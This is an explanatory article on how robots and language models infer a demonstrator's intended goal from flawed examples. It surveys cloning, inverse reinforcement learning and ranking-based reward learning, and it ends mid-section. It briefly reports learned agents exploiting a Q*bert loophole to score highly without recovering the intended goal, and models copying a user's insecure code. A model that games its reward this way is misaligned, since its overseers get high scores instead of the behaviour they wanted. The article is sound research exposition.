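# Inferring intended behaviour from flawed demonstrations given in context

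## What is a flawed demonstration, and what can a learner do with one?

Learning from demonstration means teaching a machine a task by showing it examples instead of writing out rules. Roboticists have used it for decades, for instance by guiding a robot's arm through a movement, and people do much the same with language models when they paste worked examples into a prompt. The people who give the examples make mistakes, which the learner can either repeat or handle in some other way.

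Suppose an office worker wants an assistant to handle expense claims. The worker files eight claims while the assistant watches, and puts one taxi receipt under meals, although the company has a travel category. The worker doesn't mention the receipt and then hands over the remaining claims, which include more taxi receipts.

The assistant can copy the filing as shown and put taxis under meals from now on. It can treat that filing as a mistake and put taxis under travel. Or it can suppose that the worker had an unstated reason. Perhaps the company counts a taxi to a client dinner as part of the cost of the dinner. In that case, most taxis belong under travel and a few under meals, and the assistant needs to find out which. All three readings fit the eight claims and differ only in how to file later taxi receipts.

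### Copying behaviour and inferring intent

A demonstration is an example of someone or something doing a task, such as a robot's trajectory, an input with its answer, or a piece of work that a user places in a prompt. Intent is what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, which may differ from what they did. In in-context learning, a trained model changes its behaviour because of examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). Researchers disagree about whether the model then learns a new task or only recognises one it already knows.

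Behavioural cloning trains a learner to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function (a numerical statement of the goal) that best explains the observed behaviour. The learner can then plan its own actions towards that goal.

MacGlashan and Littman (2015), in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, compared the two approaches on a 30 by 30 grid, where a blue square was the goal and some of the other colours were obstacles. Both learners were trained on four demonstrated routes. The copier, a decision tree that predicted the demonstrator's next move, never reached the blue square after the experimenters moved it. The other learner, which inferred what each colour was worth and planned up to 45 steps ahead, reached the new goal without hitting an obstacle. It took about 8 seconds to train, against about a quarter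 of a second for the decision tree. It also had an advantage, because it was given information about how each move would change its position and the square colours as features for describing the goal.

The demonstrations in that test were perfect, so it shows an advantage in new situations but doesn't test how the methods handle mistakes. There, the contrast between them is less clear. A cloning algorithm treats the misfiled taxi like any other training example, but if the same pile has twenty taxis filed under travel, it will probably still learn to file taxis there. Cloning is most vulnerable to mistakes the demonstrator makes every time. Inferring intent can also fail, because the learner must assume something about how the demonstrator goes wrong, and that assumption may be false.

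### Kinds of flaw

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, analyse three ways people fail when teaching robots: incorrect demonstrations, undemonstrated states and ambiguous demonstrations. They define these failures using three sets: $B$ contains every correct way of performing the task, $D$ contains the demonstrations so far, and $R$ contains everything the robot can do after learning from them.

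A teacher has given an incorrect demonstration if $D$ contains something outside $B$, that is, if $D \setminus B \neq \emptyset$. Undemonstrated states remain if $B \setminus (R \cup D) \neq \emptyset$, meaning that part of the task is missing from the demonstrations and the robot has not worked it out for itself. An ambiguous demonstration, in their usage, is a redundant one, so similar to earlier demonstrations that the robot's performance barely changes. In everyday usage, an ambiguous example is one that fits several goals, so a redundant example can still be clear.

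Sena and Howard recruited 36 workers at a horticultural site, none with a background in robotics, to teach a robot arm to pick plants out of a 100-plant tray. The workers demonstrated the wrong plant 10 times, gave 150 redundant demonstrations and left 2,430 states undemonstrated. These counts are not directly comparable, because an undemonstrated state is a position in the tray and an error is a whole demonstration. The error count also covers only wrong-plant demonstrations, not clumsy grabs at the right plant. Even so, the workers' omissions seem to have hurt their teaching far more than their errors did.

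The category "incorrect demonstration" is too coarse for questions about intent. Sena and Howard mention two different causes. The teacher may not yet be able to operate the robot, or may forget halfway through which object they had chosen. The table splits this category by cause and keeps the other two failures, using "ambiguous" in its everyday sense.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | In the expense case |
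|---|---|---|
| Slip | An isolated mistake that the demonstrator would correct if someone pointed it out | The worker means to click "travel" and clicks "meals" |
| Systematic error | A mistake that recurs in the same form because of a false belief, a bias or a lack of skill | The worker thinks taxis count as meals and files every one there |
| Lack of skill | The demonstrator knows the goal but performs the task badly | The worker cannot split a hotel bill between two categories, so the whole bill goes under one |
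| Failed attempt | The demonstrator tries for a result and does not get it | The form rejects a receipt three times and the worker gives up |
| Ambiguous example | The example fits more than one goal | The only taxi receipt is for a ride to a client dinner |
| Situation never shown | The examples leave out part of the task | None of the eight claims includes a ferry ticket |

The rows overlap, because someone who lacks a skill often fails the same way each time, which is also a systematic error.

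### Which flaws leave evidence of intent

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action the person did not intend, and examines roughly 1,000 incidents. In one kind, the capture error, a familiar routine takes over from a similar but rarer one. For example, a driver who means to stop at the fish shop follows the usual route and arrives home without fish. Norman also observed that people catch many slips as they make them. A learner can use this, because a person who catches a slip usually tries to correct it.

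Robot data contain such repairs. *$R^3$* (2026) includes runs in which an expert told a robot, step by step, which block to push. In one run, the expert told the robot to move a red moon, the robot moved a blue one, and the expert's next step was to correct the mistake. A learner can infer from the repair which move the expert wanted. In another run, the robot pushed the wrong block by accident and the push happened to complete the task. Nobody corrected it, so the motion alone looks competent, and a learner can detect the accident only from the mismatch with the instruction. The training method in *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses retries to locate the mistaken segments of a demonstration, then gives those segments less weight when the robot learns to imitate.

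Sometimes the demonstrator signals a mistake aloud. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), an adult said "There!" after some actions and "Woops!" after others. The infants copied almost twice as many of the "There!" actions as the "Woops!" actions.

Systematic errors are harder to spot. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, describes a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 by a slip, and a junior doctor who fails to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney disease because the doctor doesn't know it needs adjusting. The slip will probably stand out against the physician's other prescriptions. The junior doctor's prescriptions for such patients will all be consistent, and the doctor has no reason to hesitate or go back, so a learner with no other evidence would find nothing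 odd in them. Habit can make a slip systematic too, since Norman's driver could miss the fish shop every week and would still call it a mistake each time.

How a learner treats a systematic deviation depends on its method. *GRAIL* (2026) tested programs that infer an agent's goal from its movements. Behavioural cloning learned the systematic deviations, while methods that assume near-optimal behaviour treated them as noise. Learning the deviations helped there because the task was to recognise agents that deviated in the same way, but it would be a liability for an assistant that is about to take over the filing.

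When a demonstrator lacks skill, much of what a learner can infer depends on whether the person is erratic or constrained. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) distinguishes noisy, inconsistent demonstrators from competent ones who work under a constraint, for example because they cannot make every movement the robot can. An erratic demonstrator's attempts vary in quality, and the differences between the better and worse ones suggest what the person was trying to do. A constrained demonstrator may never perform the best action, so a learner cannot rely on finding it in the data, but the place where the person ends up may still show the goal.

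A failed attempt can show a learner what the demonstrator meant to do. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) had an adult try and fail to do something with each of five toys. With a toy dumbbell, the adult pulled at the ends and a hand slipped off each time. Ten 18-month-olds who saw only the failures performed the intended act in 80 percent of their 50 trials. Ten who saw the adult succeed did so in 76 percent of their 50 trials, and children in two control groups, who saw neither, did so in 20 to 24 percent. Only 10 percent of children pulled the dumbbell apart after watching a mechanical device make the same slipping movements, compared with 60 percent after watching a person.

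Meltzoff concluded that the children understood what the adult meant to do. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) questioned this in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*. They showed some infants only the toys' starting and final states, with a screen hiding the adult's handling, and showed others the relevant parts of the toys next to each other. Over a 20-second response period, both groups performed the target acts as often as infants who had watched the failed attempts. So infants may get some of the information from how the objects fit together. The dispute matters a great deal for child psychology but less for machine learning, where it is enough for a learner to recover the goal, even if it does so from the objects.

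Robots have also learned from failures, though by a cruder method. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, treated a failed demonstration as an example of what not to do and examined two methods that deliberately avoid repeating it. *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* describes a robot that learned ping-pong by trying movements close to the failed human ones but not identical to them. The failed movements were close to successful ones, so the robot learned faster this way than with a random strategy. It also became more reliable than any individual demonstrator.

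A learner needs context to interpret an ambiguous demonstration. Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005), in *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, had an adult make a toy mouse hop across a mat. When the mouse ended up in a toy house, infants usually put it in the house and ignored the hopping, but when there was no house, they copied the adult's action. A situation that nobody demonstrated gives the learner less information, because there is no behaviour to interpret. The assistant can choose a sensible category for the ferry ticket only if it has already worked out what the categories are for.

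### Two unknowns and one set of examples

Examples are evidence about both the goal and the demonstrator, but a learner sees only their combined effect. A careless worker who means to file taxis under travel can produce the same eight claims as a careful worker whose company books dinner taxis as meals.

How a learner interprets a demonstration depends heavily on how often it thinks the demonstrator makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi did go to a client dinner, that one company in a hundred has the dinner rule, and that any misfiled taxi receipt lands under meals. If the assistant thinks the worker misfiles one receipt in twenty, a slip is about five times as likely as an exception. If it thinks the worker misfiles one in a thousand, the same receipt is about ten times as likely to be an exception as a slip. The assistant could estimate the error rate from the other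 receipts, but to count errors it must already know the correct filing, which is what it was trying to learn.

The worker's purpose in filing the claims also matters. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people systematically changed their behaviour when they were teaching a task instead of just performing it. If the worker chose these eight claims as a lesson, a strange one might well have been included on purpose, but it probably wasn't if the worker was just filing the morning's pile while the assistant watched.

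AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and people often use examples to show a model what that is. A model can follow the examples exactly and still do something nobody wanted. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) describe a novice programmer who gives a model code with security holes, which makes the model more likely to write code with holes of its own. They say that a model that follows its context "learns too much", because it picks up the pattern of the user's errors along with the user's intent. They were writing about models that are now several generations old. A model that corrected everything that looks odd would also make mistakes, because it would move the dinner taxi to travel and break a rule that the worker meant to keep.

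## How do robots learn a goal from people who perform the task badly?

The assistant in the expense case could not interpret one odd receipt without some idea of how often the worker makes mistakes. Roboticists face the same problem when an amateur guides a robot's arm or plays a game for a machine to learn from. Their methods for handling the demonstrator's errors all add something to the demonstrations: repeated attempts at the same task, labels on the failures, a record of who demonstrated what, a ranking, or an assumption about how noise affects performance.

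### Why a copy rarely beats the original

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Behavioural cloning chooses the policy parameters $\theta$ that make the demonstrator's recorded actions most probable, by maximising $\prod \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over all recorded pairs of situation $s$ and action $a$. This product has no term for the goal, so the algorithm fits a clumsy grab as closely as a good one.

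Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, expect a cloned policy to perform about as well as the demonstrator does on average, or slightly better if the demonstrator's errors are more or less random. A clone that always takes the most common action mostly avoids occasional, varied mistakes. But if a driver takes the same wrong exit in 70 percent of runs, that clone will take it every time and do worse than the driver. A clone also makes small errors of its own, which lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover.

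Their measurements mostly fit this account. Across nine tasks (two simulated robots and seven Atari video games), the cloned policies scored below the demonstrator's average in six. The limit isn't strict, though, since the clone scored 1,014 on Q\*bert, where the best demonstration scored 850.

### Noisy choices

Inverse reinforcement learning does refer to a goal, but it needs some assumption about how goals produce behaviour. If a learner assumes that people always choose the best action, a single bad move rules out the goal they actually had. Most methods therefore use the noisy-rationality model, also called the Boltzmann model, which psychologists and economists use as well:

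$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, including its later consequences, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. When $\beta = 0$, every action is equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large, the person almost always takes the best one.

In the expense case, suppose the worker chooses only between travel and meals, and the correct category has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0. A worker at a company with no dinner rule then misfiles a taxi with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta})$. As before, one company in a hundred has the rule. The assistant sees one dinner taxi filed under meals.

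| $\beta$ | Chance that the worker misfiles a receipt | Probability that the company has the dinner rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 27% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 60% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 92% |

The worker probably filed the receipt by mistake if $\beta = 3$, but was probably following a rule if $\beta = 7$. At $\beta = 0$ the worker files at random, so the assistant learns nothing about the categories from the receipt.

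The model also implies that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. If filing a taxi under gifts had a value of −2 because it would trigger an audit, then at $\beta = 3$ the worker would choose meals about 400 times as often as gifts. This is plausible for lapses of attention but fits false beliefs badly, since someone with a false belief can make a serious mistake every time.

The table is a very small example of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The learner starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function, multiplies it by the model's probability of the demonstrated actions under that reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Having a probability for every candidate goal is useful when there is little evidence. On larger problems this method takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to recalculate the value of each action for every candidate reward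 function.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning usually settles on one reward function. It describes behaviour by features, which are measurable quantities such as distance covered or number of collisions, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them, $\theta \cdot f$. Many policies can produce the same average features as the demonstrations. The method picks the most random of these to avoid assuming preferences that the demonstrations don't show. This is equivalent to finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable under the noisy-rationality model, with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights. When actions have predictable effects, the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))$. Training compares the demonstrated averages with those predicted by the current weights. If the demonstrators collide less often than predicted,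 training lowers the weight on collisions.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, prove that when a learner matches averages and treats a mixed group of demonstrators as one expert, the policy it recovers earns exactly the group's average reward. Suppose the true goal gives 10 points for each delivery and takes away 5 for each collision, and the demonstrators average four deliveries and two collisions. They earn 30 points on average, and so does any policy with the same averages.

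That result concerns a policy that reproduces the demonstrators' noise along with their preferences. A learner can instead always choose the best action under the inferred reward, and it will beat the demonstrators if their mistakes were random in the way the model assumes. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, accept that this can work when demonstrations are slightly suboptimal, but argue that in general neither the Bayesian nor the maximum-entropy method yields a policy much better than poor demonstrations.

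### Several attempts at one path

A skilled pilot can fly a radio-controlled helicopter through a loop but can't easily write down the path it should follow. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) had an expert fly each aerobatic manoeuvre several times. Each flight was flawed in a different way, so the researchers treated the flights as distorted copies of a single path the pilot intended.

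Simple averaging would not recover that path. If one loop begins after three seconds and another after four, averaging the positions second by second mixes part of a loop with level flight, and no helicopter could fly the result. Coates and colleagues used this model instead:

$$y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + \delta^k_j + \text{noise}$$

In this equation, $y^k_j$ is the helicopter's state and controls at step $j$ of flight $k$, and $z$ is the hidden intended path. The index $\tau^k_j$ gives the moment on the intended path that the step corresponds to, so pilots can fly the same figure at different speeds. The term $\delta^k_j$ accounts for slow drift, since even an expert wanders from the starting position during repeated flips. A further equation constrains the hidden path to roughly obey the helicopter's physics.

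The algorithm alternates between estimating the hidden path and estimating the timing of each flight. It starts with a guess at the timing and estimates the path with a Kalman smoother, a standard tool for tracking a moving object through noisy measurements. It then stretches or compresses each flight in time to fit that path as closely as possible, and estimates the path again. The aligned flights also provide data for a more accurate physics model of each moment in the manoeuvre.

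The pilot also gave advice, such as keeping flips and rolls in one place and loops in a vertical plane. The algorithm treats such advice as another noisy observation of the intended path, because nobody can flip a helicopter perfectly in place.

The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the ones the pilot flew, although nobody had specified that loops should be round. The hardest test was the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings backwards and forwards with its tail pointing down, like an upside-down pendulum. Repeated attempts to fly it using a hand-written path failed, but the helicopter flew the inferred path on the first try, and better than the pilot had. Coates and colleagues report that, across the manoeuvres, their controllers flew as well as the pilot and often better.

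Some of this success came from better control rather than a better idea of what the pilot wanted. When the team added data from the helicopter's own flights to the physics model and kept the intended path the same, the average position error over a complete airshow fell from 3.29 metres to 1.75.

The method can correct the pilot's errors because it uses several flights that go wrong in different ways. An error common to all the flights would remain. If the pilot flattened the top of every loop, the inferred loop would have a flat top too, unless the pilot's advice covered it.

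### Attempts labelled as failures

Sometimes nobody can provide even one success. The donut method of Grollman and Billard, which avoids repeating failed demonstrations, takes its name from the shape of a probability distribution. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, explain it in detail. In learning from successes, a robot arm in a given position would move at roughly the average velocity that the demonstrators used there. The donut distribution instead makes that average unlikely and the velocities around it likely:

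$$D(x) = 2\,N(x;\mu,\Sigma_{\text{wide}}) - N(x;\mu,\Sigma_{\text{narrow}})$$

Both bell curves $N$ are centred on the demonstrators' average $\mu$, so subtracting the narrow one leaves a dip in the middle with a ring around it. The depth of the dip and the width of the ring depend on how much the failed attempts differed. The robot stays close to the attempts where they agree, on the assumption that people repeat the parts they are sure of, and tries something further away where the attempts vary.

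The robot had to flip a foam block so that it stood on end in one test, and launch a ball into a basket with a catapult in another. For each task, it started from two failed human attempts and received no score for its own tries. It needed an average of 4.2 tries to succeed with the block and 6.7 with the basket. Both tasks involve a single moving joint, and the basket result comes from only three sets of demonstrations.

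The method did poorly when there were more parameters to adjust. Grollman and Billard asked people to search for the right settings of up to four parameters, sometimes in a simulated game of mini-golf, and then gave their failed attempts to several versions of the algorithm. Overall, avoiding the failures worked less well than searching near the person's last attempt, which suggests that people improve as they practise, so the order of their attempts is informative. Even searching near the last attempt took more than 64,000 tries for one person's data in a hard case with a single correct setting. Grollman and Billard concluded that the robot mainly lacked feedback on whether its own tries were getting better.

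Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) use both successful and failed demonstrations, labelled as such. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes their method as an extension of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in which the policy should match the average features of the successes but not those of the failures. Suppose a robot is learning to carry a cup, and successful and failed runs take equally long but the cup tilts further in the failures. The contrast suggests that tilt matters, rather than speed. The method can use this difference only if someone has already listed tilt as a feature and labelled each run.

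### Demonstrators of different skill

When many people contribute demonstrations, some will be better than others, and a learner that knows who gave which demonstration can estimate how far to trust each person. An earlier method called ILEED (2022) did this for behavioural cloning. It treats each demonstrator as a noisy approximation of an expert. IRLEED, the method of Beliaev and Pedarsani, works with inverse reinforcement learning and allows people to be biased as well as noisy:

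$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

Everyone shares the true reward weights $\theta$, but demonstrator $i$ acts on slightly wrong weights $\theta + \epsilon_i$, with reliability $\beta_i$. A careless worker has a low $\beta_i$, while a worker who wrongly believes that taxis count as meals has a large $\epsilon_i$ but may still have a high $\beta_i$.

The algorithm starts with guesses for all three quantities and improves them in turn. To update the shared weights, it compares each person's average features with those the model predicts for them, and multiplies the difference by $\beta_i$. A demonstrator with a $\beta_i$ of 5 therefore has ten times as much influence per unit of difference as one with a $\beta_i$ of 0.5. The algorithm raises $\beta_i$ when the person does better at their own apparent goal than the model predicts, and lowers it when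 they do worse.

In a grid world, simulated demonstrators visited one corner more often than the true reward justified. Ordinary maximum-entropy learning gave that corner too much reward, and IRLEED largely removed the excess. Over 121 combinations of noise and bias, IRLEED's policies did 30.3 percent better on average. In a simulated landing task with noisy and biased demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, compared with 0.84 times for ILEED and 0.81 times for IQ, the inverse-reinforcement-learning method that IRLEED builds on. When all the demonstrators were good, the three methods scored within a few percent of one another.

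IRLEED is less useful when better demonstrations are available. When one expert and two weaker policies demonstrated how to make a one-legged robot hop, IRLEED beat IQ on the mixed data but did worse than a learner trained on the expert's demonstrations alone.

Knowing who gave each demonstration is not enough to tell which part of the behaviour is bias. The algorithm could explain all the data with a shared reward of zero and a separate bias for each person, so Beliaev and Pedarsani add a penalty on large biases. In the grid world they also drew the biases at random around zero, so different people tended to be wrong in different ways. If everyone shares a bias, such as every worker in an office thinking that taxis count as meals, the method will probably infer that it is part of the goal.

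### Ranked demonstrations

A person who can't do a task well can often tell which of two attempts was better. Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which learns from such judgments. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, whereas T-REX infers one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Such a reward can score behaviour that nobody demonstrated higher than any of the demonstrations.

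T-REX trains a neural network $\hat r_\theta(s)$ to assign a reward to each state and adds up the rewards along a trajectory to get its predicted return, $R$. For a pair in which trajectory $j$ ranks above trajectory $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

The fraction is the noisy-rationality model again, with $\beta = 1$. Here the person ranking the trajectories makes the noisy choice, between two whole trajectories, so the demonstrator can be arbitrarily bad.

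Suppose a robot runs 2 metres in one demonstration and 6 metres in a better one, and the network has a single weight $w$, the reward per metre. At $w = 0.1$, the predicted returns are 0.2 and 0.6. The probability that the 6-metre run is better is then $e^{0.6}/(e^{0.2}+e^{0.6}) = 0.60$, and the loss is 0.51. At $w = 0.5$, the returns are 1 and 3, the probability is 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13. At $w = -0.1$, the loss would be 0.91. Training reduces the loss, so it increases $w$.

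The second step is reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises by trial and error to maximise the learned reward. At $w = 0.5$ a 20-metre run would earn 10, so practice pushes the robot far past the 6 metres it saw. The comparison also rules out the useless answer of zero reward in every state. Any demonstration would count as optimal under that reward, but the loss on this pair would be 0.69, which is worse than at $w = 0.5$.

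A handful of demonstrations gives few pairs to compare, so T-REX cuts the demonstrations into short clips and compares those, assuming that a clip from a better demonstration is usually better. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips.

T-REX was tested on three simulated running robots and eight Atari games. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents and were ranked by their true scores. For the games, the network's input was the screen with the score and number of lives hidden. T-REX was compared with BCO, a form of behavioural cloning that needs no record of the demonstrator's actions, and GAIL, which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. T-REX beat both methods on seven of the eight games. It also beat the best demonstration on seven games, and scored more than twice as much on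 four. On two of the three robots it surpassed the demonstrations at every quality level, but on the third, a four-legged robot called Ant, it did worse than the better set of demonstrations.

Among the exceptions, T-REX scored zero on Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235, and on Pong its learned reward came to favour long games with no clear winner. On Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800, even though its learned reward tracked the true score badly for play better than the demonstrations. The agent had learned to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. A very high score therefore does not prove that the method recovered the demonstrator's goal.

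Real rankings contain mistakes, and T-REX tolerated a fair number of them. On a hopping robot, it still worked when about 15 percent of the pairs were ranked incorrectly. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The workers' combined judgments were right for 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator on five of the eight games. Another test replaced the rankings with the assumption that an agent's later attempts were better than its earlier ones, much as Grollman and Billard had done with people. On most of the robot tasks, this worked about as well as the true ranking.

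Evidence from human players is more limited. When given novices' demonstrations ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best human attempt on three of five games.

### Rankings made by adding noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), from Brown and colleagues, removes the need for a person to rank anything. It works in four steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. Run the clone many times, replacing some of its actions with random ones, from a small share up to all of them.
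3. Rank the runs by the amount of noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Train a reward on this ranking with T-REX's loss, then practise with reinforcement learning.

The method assumes the clone performs better than random behaviour and gets steadily worse as noise increases. If so, anything that becomes more common with noise, such as falling over, is probably bad, and anything that becomes less common is probably good. One demonstration per robot and ten per game were enough to produce 100 ranked runs.

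Each score below is the best of three training runs. The two methods started from different demonstrations, so each method's scores should be compared with its own best demonstration, not with the other method's scores.

| Task | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
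| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX also beat the best demonstration on two simulated robots, by 77 percent on Hopper and 418 percent on HalfCheetah, although GAIL did even better on Hopper. On the Atari games, D-REX's average gain over the best demonstration was 39 percent, excluding Q\*bert, where its score again came from a loophole in the game. An agent that earned a point for each moment it survived did worse than D-REX on every game except Pong, so the learned rewards reflect more than survival.

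Brown and colleagues also give a condition under which a learner is certain to beat the demonstrator:

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the return of the best possible policy minus the demonstrator's average return, which is how much the demonstrator could improve. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the reward adds 2 to the right side. Small errors in the inferred goal add up over a long task, and the closer the demonstrator is to the best policy, the smaller those errors must be for the inequality to hold.

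Ranking runs by noise can reward a demonstrator's bad habits. Suppose the demonstrator swerves left at every junction out of habit. The clone will swerve too, and random actions will disrupt the habit, so the runs with the most swerving will rank highest. D-REX would then learn that swerving is good. A person ranking real demonstrations could correct this if at least one of them lacked the swerve.

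Chen and colleagues object to something else, namely that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. They show that with three runs its loss puts the middle run's return exactly halfway between the other two, whether the middle run had 1 percent noise or 50 percent. Real performance doesn't fall in this way. In their tests on ten games and robot tasks, it followed an S-shaped curve:

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1+\exp(-k(\eta - x_0))} + y_0$$

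Here $\eta$ is the share of random actions, and the other four numbers set the curve's height, steepness and position. For example, with $c = 100$, $k = -20$, $x_0 = 0.3$ and $y_0 = 0$, a policy with 1 percent noise scores 99.7 and one with 50 percent noise scores 1.8. D-REX would give either about 50. The S-curve explained 99.6 percent of the variation in the tests, compared with 81.2 percent for D-REX's assumption.

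SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression) first runs an existing form of inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It then adds different amounts of noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward and fits an S-curve relating score to noise level. Finally, it trains a new reward whose total for each run matches the curve at that run's noise level. The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward.

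On three simulated robots, SSRR's policies earned 2.6 to 3.3 times as much reward as the best demonstration, while D-REX's earned 1.3 to 1.8 times as much. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards agreed best with the true reward, which someone who needed these methods in practice would not have.

They also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five weak demonstrations. The robot's returns were 32 percent faster than the demonstrator's and had 40 percent more topspin. Those figures cover only successful strokes, and the robot succeeded 75 percent of the time.

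Later work casts doubt on how much the shape of the curve matters. According to Li, Pan and colleagues (*Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, 2023), a 2021 study of SSRR found that its gains came mainly from the assumption that more noise means worse performance, which D-REX also makes. Li and colleagues still consider the size of the difference between two runs useful, but they estimate it from the distance between the policies that produced the runs instead of from a curve.

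Adding noise is one way to make a policy worse, but it doesn't always work well. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that random actions do little harm while a robot is standing idle. Random behaviour also isn't the worst possible, because a robot that should run forwards does worse by running backwards than by twitching on the spot. They tried training handicapped policies instead, for example with fewer demonstrations or smaller networks. On HalfCheetah, one variant received 6.4 times as much reward as the best demonstration. On Ant, every variant received only about 61 percent as much as the best demonstration. A more severe handicap did not always produce a worse policy. A policy could perform well under a mild penalty and a severe one, yet act at random under the penalty in between. A learner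 trained on a ranking that wrongly assumes more handicapped policies are worse will learn the wrong reward.

### Mistakes that are worth keeping

All these methods are meant to discount the demonstrator's errors. But an error followed by a recovery also shows how to recover, and a learner that sees only clean demonstrations may not learn what to do after dropping something.

Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues wanted disabled people to be able to teach a robot to help them at home. For *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN* (2018, first released in 2016), one person used a mouse and keyboard to demonstrate two tasks in a virtual room: putting a small box on a shelf, and pushing a box into a marked area without grasping it. The demonstrator missed grasps, bumped the arm into shelves, dropped the box and pushed it too far, and tried to correct each mistake.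 The researchers kept all of this in the training data, including the attempts that failed completely.

Rahmatizadeh and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the demonstrator's next movement, a form of behavioural cloning, and used it to control a real robot arm. The real gripper, boxes and friction all differed from the virtual ones, so the robot made many mistakes, but it often corrected them. For example, if the gripper slid past the box without touching it, the robot tried again from a point closer to the middle of the box. It completed the shelf task in 80 percent of trials and the pushing task in 60 percent. They argue that it would rarely have finished a task without these corrections.

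The network's design also mattered. A box that has to move diagonally can be pushed first on its short side or first on its long side, and a learner that averages the two will push on the corner. In simulation, networks that predicted a single average movement never completed the pushing task. A network that could represent several possible next movements and had a memory of what it had already done completed the task in 95 percent of trials.

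The evidence that the flawed demonstrations helped is observational, because the researchers did not train a second robot on only clean demonstrations for comparison. It also comes from training on hundreds of demonstrations per task, and does not cover a robot that sees one flawed example at run time. Still, it is a reason to be careful about cleaning data, because deleting every run in which the box fell would also have deleted the examples of how to pick it up again. This argument for keeping mistakes applies only when the demonstrator recovers from them, since a cloning algorithm can learn only how to drop the box from a run in which it stays on the floor.

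## Can a learner tell the goal apart from the mistakes?

If all the demonstrators make the same mistake, several of the robotics methods treat it as part of the goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that more data cannot fix this. A learner could know exactly what a person would do in every situation and still not be able to tell what the person wants, unless it also assumes something about what people want or how they go wrong.

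### Four explanations of one filing habit

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Every reward function fits this policy with some planner, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever $R$ is.

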